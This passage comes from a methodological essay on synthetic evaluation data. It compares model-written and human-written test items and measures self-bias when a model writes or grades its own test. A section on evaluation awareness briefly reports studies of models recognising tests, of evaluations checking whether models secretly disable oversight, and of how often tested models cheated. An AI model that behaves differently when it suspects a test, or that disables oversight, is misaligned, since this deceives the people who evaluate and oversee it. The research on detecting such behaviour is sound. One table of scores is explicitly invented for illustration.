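Perez and colleagues' datasets on advanced AI risks allow a similar comparison of behaviour rather than ability. They contain about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as desire for power and willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and models wrote the rest.

Other researchers later gave both versions to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If the versions measured the same behaviour equally well, each model should have given similar shares of risky answers on both, but the shares differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 points for Haiku. The difference was statistically significant in at least 14 of the 16 categories. The significance test used four repeated runs of the same questions, so it does not measure how much the results would vary with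 new questions from the same writers.

In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25 percent of the human-written questions and 88 percent of the model-written ones. A marking error could account for part of the gap. The researchers found inverted answer keys in the power-seeking category, and if the inversion affected only the model-written version, the correct figure would be 12 percent, not 88.

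The two versions differed in many other ways. The human-written questions always ended with a prompt for the answer, while the model-written ones never did and had inconsistent formatting. Some of the questions appeared ten or more times. A simple classifier could separate the human and model questions by their embeddings with 99 percent accuracy.

The researchers generated new questions with a more capable model, using the original examples and category definitions. They also extracted common topics from the human-written questions and added them to the prompts. The difference in responses fell to two or three points, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 70 percent.

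The responses became this similar only after the researchers added the human topics, which suggests that the mix of topics mattered. This comes closer to evidence about coverage than the reading tests do. But the generator also changed, and the researchers did not vary names, ages or other default values separately. Their final datasets used improved examples and filtered out poor items but left out the human topics to encourage variety, so the small gap may not apply to these datasets.

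A gap between the model-written and human-written versions does not show which is better. A model from a different company rated the original model-written questions 8.1 out of 10 for quality, compared with 7.2 for the human-written ones. People also have default topics, and copying those topics could make the two tests more similar without making either a better measure of real behaviour.

### Whether artificial details give a test away

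A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in real use, so artificial details could also distort a score in this way. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports signals inside Llama 3.3 70B that distinguish test prompts from real ones. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to identify tests and explain their reasoning. Formatting and "synthetic inputs", which include obviously invented names, together made up over 90 percent of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but these stated reasons may not be the real causes. In *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged tests of whether models would secretly disable oversight. It mentioned contradictory instructions in 97 percent of cases, and names were not among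 the ten most frequent reasons listed. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that more realistic user prompts did little to make whole conversations convincing, because the scenarios and the course of the conversations still looked unnatural. Anthropic reports that giving an automated tester real codebases and instructions raised its tests' success rate in realism comparisons from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, without significantly changing how often the tested models cheated. But *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* shows that this success rate depends on the order in which a judge sees the transcripts, so it is an uncertain measure. None of these experiments changed default values alone, so they cannot show whether naming a customer John Smith helps a model recognise a test.

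### An experiment that would isolate default values

To measure the effect of default values, researchers would need to vary the values and the writer separately. They could start with a list of situations, such as a customer disputing a card payment, and fix the question and the correct answer for each. They would then draw two sets of names, ages and other details, one from the generator's measured defaults and one from the target distribution. The generator and a group of people would each write every situation twice, once with each set of values. Here are invented scores for one tested model:

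| Writer | Default values | Target values |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 88% | 85% |
| People | 75% | 73% |

Scores are 15 points higher on the ordinary synthetic test than on the human-written test with target values. Changing the values in the generated items removes three of those points, and the remaining 12 come from other differences between the generator and the human writers. The values also make a two-point difference when people write the items, so their effect does not depend much on the generator's style. If the values mattered only in generated items, the reason might be that the generator writes easier stories around its default values.

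A further set should use values newly drawn from the generator's defaults, to show how much the scores change when the values differ but their frequencies do not. SHELF's developer used a similar control when testing whether words in the documents revealed their labels. Deleting the label words lowered the average score by 3.4 points, while deleting the same number of random words barely changed it. Even without the label words, the average was 0.76 on the synthetic documents and 0.42 on the book passages, so the label words explained only a small part of the gap.

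The researchers could also run a swap test on finished items to separate the effect of a stated name or age from that of the story written around it. For each model, they could compare the change in score with the change predicted by the score-error formula. If the score changed much more than predicted, the new values probably altered the items in other ways.

Reviewers who do not know an item's source should check that its answer is still correct, because changing a patient's age, for example, can change the diagnosis. If one version of a situation fails, the researchers should remove that situation from every set so that the sets still contain the same problems. All items should also have the same format and similar lengths.

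The experiment should include at least two generators with different defaults and several tested models of similar ability, because the rankings of similar models are most likely to change. Choosing tested models from companies that did not make the generators would reduce the risk of self-bias.

Detecting small effects would require a large test. If changing the values altered whether a model was right on 10 percent of items, a test would need about 2,000 pairs of items to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point change in the model's score at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting that the change was two points larger for one model than for another would take roughly twice as many pairs, if the two models' results varied independently. The pairs should come from distinct situations, since clustered items would make the estimate less precise.

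## Checking whether a test favours the model that wrote it

Van Elburg and colleagues ranked five language models on synthetic questions written by GPT-4o, which was one of the five. A model may have an advantage on a test that it wrote, graded, or both, and researchers call this advantage self-bias. The model may have written about subjects it knows well, or in phrasing it handles easily. It may also repeat a mistake that it made in the answer key, and its wrong answer would be marked correct.

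To check for self-bias, a developer can have several models each write a test from the same specification, then run every model on every test. The results form a table with one row per model and one column per test. The diagonal contains each model's score on the test it wrote.

### Reading the diagonal

A model can also score high on its own test because the test is easy or the model is strong. In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had eight models write multiple-choice questions about indirect and playful comments on Chinese social media. Human annotators removed or repaired faulty questions, and all eight models answered the remaining 4,735. Claude Opus 4.7 got 90 percent of its own questions right but only 60 percent of the others. The other seven models averaged 87 percent on Claude's questions, so those questions were easy, which explains much of the 30-point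 gap.

It is fairer to ask how much a model's lead over the others grows on its own test:

own-test advantage = lead on its own questions − lead on other writers' questions

A model's lead is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the other models. The figures below give each writer's questions equal weight and leave out the other models' scores on questions they wrote themselves:

| Model | Accuracy on its own questions | Other models on the same questions | Lead on its own questions | Lead on other writers' questions | Own-test advantage |
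|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82% | 45% | +37 | +1 | +36 |
| GPT 5.5 | 97% | 78% | +19 | −5 | +24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 87% | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 96% | 93% | +3 | +19 | −16 |

Across all eight models, the average advantage on a model's own questions was 12.7 points, even though people had confirmed every answer. Qwen was an exception because its questions were so easy that it had little room to outscore the other models. Kimi K2.6 was a stranger exception, scoring 32 percent on its own questions while the other models averaged 70.

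Żatuchin (2026) notes in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* that the average equals the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of all the other cells, because each model and each test appears on the diagonal exactly once. To check whether chance could explain the result, Żatuchin pairs the tested models one-to-one with the writers in every possible way, recalculates the average for each pairing, and counts how many pairings give a figure at least as large as the real one. Five models allow 120 pairings, but three allow only six, so even a perfect diagonal could arise by chance one time in six.

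Adding models helps more than adding trials. For the kind of data Żatuchin studied, a table of five models with 200 trials per cell would detect a true advantage of five points 66 percent of the time. Raising the trials to 3,000 per cell increases this to 85 percent, while using eight models with 200 trials per cell increases it to 86 percent.

Hong and colleagues rank the models by their accuracy on questions that other models wrote. This removes the direct advantage a model has on its own questions, but each model then answers a slightly different set of questions. GPT 5.5 leads Claude by 63.0 to 59.7 percent on this measure, partly because GPT's score includes Claude's easy questions. On the questions that neither model wrote, with equal weight for each of the six writers, Claude leads by 60.1 to 56.8 percent. To compare two models, a developer should use only questions that neither of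 them wrote.

### Three models that each ranked themselves first

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied self-bias in translation, mostly from languages that models write poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 short texts per language direction, and all three translated every text. To encourage variety, the prompts set a topic, subtopic, length and style. In the main experiment, the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations from 1 to 6, and the researchers converted the grades into ranks for each text.

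They define the self-bias of model *i* as:

bias(*i*) = θ(*i*, *i*) − average of θ(*i*, *j*) over the other models *j*

Here θ(*i*, *j*) is the average rank of model *i*'s translations when model *j* writes the texts and grades the results. A rank of 1 is the best, so a negative bias means that a model ranks itself more favourably than the others rank it. The table shows the average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish:

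| Translator | Gemini writes and grades | GPT-4.1 writes and grades | Claude writes and grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

For Claude, the self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2, or −0.550. The figures for Gemini and GPT-4.1 are −0.261 and −0.294. Each model ranked first on its own test, and Claude ranked last on the other two. A developer who used only one model's test to choose a translator would have chosen the model that wrote the test.

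### Writing the test and grading the answers

Xu and colleagues ran two more versions of the test to separate the models' role as writers from their role as graders. In one, the models wrote the texts, but MetricX-QE, an independent program for scoring translations, graded the translations. In the other, the models graded translations of human-written texts.

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
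|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades the translations only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

The researchers conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound, but only Claude's results look like two biases adding up. The combined bias is larger than the bias from writing alone for all three models, though for Gemini and GPT-4.1 it is smaller than the bias from grading alone. The comparison is rough because the human-written texts were different from the generated ones. Grading contributed more than writing for all three models, and a developer can remove the grading bias by using an independent grader.

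In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), three models graded their own and one another's answers, and all three did worst when grading Grok's. To compare the graders fairly, the study took each model's verdict on its own answer and subtracted the other two models' average verdict on the same answer.

### Repeated habits as an explanation

Part of the writing bias arose because the generator in the main experiment also had to write a reference translation of each text, and it seems to have avoided sentences it could not translate. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without a reference, the average translation error score rose from 2.73 to 8.49. But self-bias remained without the references, at −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and −0.763 for Claude in Bemba.

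Xu and colleagues suggest that a model with a poor command of a language repeats a few patterns, which make its texts easier for the model itself to translate. They compared texts using chrF, a measure of shared character sequences. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled one another, even across topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts. The English texts showed no clear tendency of this kind.

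In 22.3 percent of Gemini's texts and 5.8 percent of GPT-4.1's, a four-word sequence recurred at least ten times. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeated a single word dozens of times, but Gemini translated it into a sensible English paragraph. When the models translated Gemini's faulty Bemba texts, the repetition carried over into 81 percent of Gemini's translations, 87 percent of GPT-4.1's and 95 percent of Claude's. Claude's own texts had no such faults, and it had the smallest bias from writing alone.

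To test the explanation, the researchers chose two sets of 50 from each model's 200 texts, those most similar to the model's other texts and those least similar:

| Texts and role | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike, writes only | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Most varied, writes only | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |
| Most alike, writes and grades | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
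| Most varied, writes and grades | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

With independent grading, the more varied texts reduced the bias for all three models, but about two thirds of it remained for Gemini and GPT-4.1. When the models also graded, the reduction was small for Claude and not significant for GPT-4.1. Writing four times as many items as needed and keeping the most varied quarter therefore helps, but does not remove the bias. The filter is based only on wording, so it cannot replace an audit of the values.

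Translation in the opposite direction gives further evidence. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the self-bias lay between −0.15 and +0.14. When they wrote in those languages and translated into English, it lay between −0.16 and −0.62. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' better command of English. That can't be the whole reason, because self-bias was also much greater for translations into English when the source texts were human-written and no generator's habits were involved.

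### What three models can establish

The significance tests of Xu and colleagues resample the texts, so they show that the result would probably hold for more texts by the same three models, but not that it would hold for other models. Żatuchin shows how much this matters, using a dataset where models chose between pieces of writing. Counting every choice separately made the models' preference for their own text look highly significant, but treating each cell of the table as one observation, which allows for ordinary differences between pairs of models, gave a *p*-value of 0.14.

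The formula also uses the other models' rankings as a stand-in for the truth. Suppose Claude was the best translator and graded accurately, while its two competitors each put themselves first and Claude second. Claude would get a self-bias of −1 despite having none. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier work on graders, because a model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be right. This objection applies less to the results with MetricX-QE, since the competitors did not grade.

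The bias was also much smaller in languages that the models write well. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-ended questions to a chatbot. In English and Korean, the self-bias of Gemini and Claude was within 0.07 of zero, but GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in both, close to its −0.22 in Bemba. For translation from Chinese to English, almost every grade was close to the maximum of 6, so any bias would have been hard to detect. Most synthetic evaluation datasets are in English, so the large figures for Bemba and Aymara are a poor guide to the bias in those datasets.

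### Mistakes that the writer repeats

Questions with a fixed answer key have another source of self-bias. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly, and one of them writes the answer key. About 20 percent of the key is then wrong. If the writer makes the same mistakes when it takes the test, it scores 100 percent. The other model, if it makes its mistakes independently, scores about 65 percent.

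Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, found that wrong answers were the main source of self-bias in their experiments. They had seven models, all now fairly old, write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and compared the results with the human-written benchmarks MATH and MMLU-Pro. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models:

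self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on the human-written test

A positive figure means that a model has an advantage on its own test. The average was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, so a model with average accuracy on the human-written mathematics test would score about 10 percent above average on its own test. This measure does not depend on the competitors' judgments, but some models had probably seen the human-written questions in training, which raises their scores on those questions and hides some self-bias.

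The researchers then changed one part of the test at a time:

| Source | What they changed | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The model rephrased the human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Topics | The model chose the questions, but a stronger model reworded and answered them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key | The model answered the human-written questions to make the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

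The sources overlap, so the figures add up to more than the total. The answer key accounts for 67 percent of their sum in mathematics and 80 percent in language understanding. A generator's default topics and values would mostly appear in the second row, so they seem to give that generator little advantage over other models, though they could still distort all models' scores.

Silencer, the proposed remedy, has four steps. The generators combine their lists of topics and other attributes, rephrase one another's questions, and reconsider their answer keys after seeing how the others answered. Silencer then merges the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the merged test as a whole. In mathematics, the first three steps reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Merging the tests reduced it to 0.022 with equal weights and to 0.014 with the adjusted weights. The whole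 process raised the correlation with scores on the human-written test from 0.79 to 0.94 and used about 30 percent more tokens.

Most of this reduction comes from dilution. If a model has an advantage of 0.100 on its own questions and none on the others, its overall advantage is 0.033 when it writes a third of the merged test and 0.014 when it writes a seventh. With equal weights, Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 for three generators and 0.008 for seven.

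### Higher scores for everyone in a search test

Self-bias can be small even when synthetic data change the scores a great deal. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) examined a test for search engines with 82 queries, of which people wrote 51, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older Google model, wrote 13. Human experts and GPT-4 both judged how relevant the retrieved passages were. Some search engines used GPT models, some T5, some both and some neither.

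Rahmani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 5,740 scores. On NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards putting the most relevant passages first, GPT-4's judgments raised scores by about 0.21 compared with human judgments. GPT-based engines gained only a further 0.018, which was not significant. On a second measure, mean average precision, GPT-4's judgments raised scores by 0.069 in general, and GPT-based engines gained a further 0.032, which was significant. They conclude that synthetic data distort absolute scores more than they distort comparisons between engines.

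That analysis covers favouritism in judging but has no term for whether GPT-based engines did especially well on queries that GPT-4 wrote. The researchers' plots suggest that they did, though with only 18 such queries, a few unusual ones could explain this.

### A new generator and the same leader

Changing the generator does not always change the ranking. Shin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *RoleConflictBench*, tested whether models pay attention to urgency when two social roles conflict, such as a scientist with a booked experiment and a family pilgrimage in the same week. GPT-4.1 wrote the 13,914 stories. To check for self-bias, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a second version and ran four models on both. A score of 0 means that a model always follows urgency, and random choices would score 50, so lower is better:

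| Tested model | Stories by GPT-4.1 | Stories by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.06 | 66.25 | −5.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.26 | 73.49 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.53 | 75.49 | −1.04 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.41 | 79.31 | −1.10 |

The models ranked in the same order, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came first even on GPT-4.1's stories. Shin and colleagues conclude that the model that wrote the stories had no advantage. The scores are less reassuring, because Flash scored almost six points higher on its own stories than on GPT-4.1's, while no other model's score changed by much more than one point. Flash's lead over GPT-4.1 grew from 1.2 to 7.2 points.

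The two models that wrote stories did better on their own stories than on each other's, by an average of 3.0 points. This could be self-bias, or Flash's stories might suit Flash for some other reason, and two generators are too few to tell. If GPT-4.1 had started with a lead of three points, the same shift would have put Flash in front. An unchanged ranking therefore shows that the conclusion held with a new generator, but it doesn't rule out self-bias.

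### When one generator is enough

One generator is usually enough when neither it nor a close relative is among the tested models, and another source supplies or checks the answers. It may also be enough when the tested models differ widely in ability. Xu and colleagues found that Bemba translation tests generated by Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude gave different results for which of those three translated best, but all ranked the weaker open models Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 in the same order.

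Using several generators is worth the expense when a tested model would otherwise write the whole test, when the leading models have similar scores, or when the items are in a language that the generator writes poorly. Comparing models from the same developer also requires a generator from another developer, since related models may share tendencies. A developer with a limited budget can have one outside model write a second test and check whether the model that wrote the first test has a smaller lead on the second. With 500 independent questions in each test and accuracies near 80 percent, the change in the lead between two models has a standard error of up to 3.6 points, so this check would detect only a large advantage.

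A clean result does not rule out defaults that all the generators share, because the check compares the tests with one another and not with the target distribution. If every generator writes only about middle-aged patients, every column of the table has the same gap, and the diagonal looks normal. Merging the tests would not fill that gap, and Silencer's weights could make a shared default worse because they favour tests that agree with the majority. If one generator did include older patients, its test might count for less.

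In the data that Żatuchin analysed, models shared a large bias but showed almost no self-bias. Five models chose between product descriptions written by people and by models. All five chose GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 percent of the time. Across product descriptions, research abstracts and film summaries, the models' extra preference for their own text was about 2 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

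A developer who uses several generators should therefore still set the important values outside the models. For example, *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, took its symptoms from a set of diagnostic rules that a psychiatrist had checked, and gave each patient one of 300 combinations of age, gender, occupation and marital status. Three language models then wrote the 24,750 cases, so each model's style affects only part of the test.
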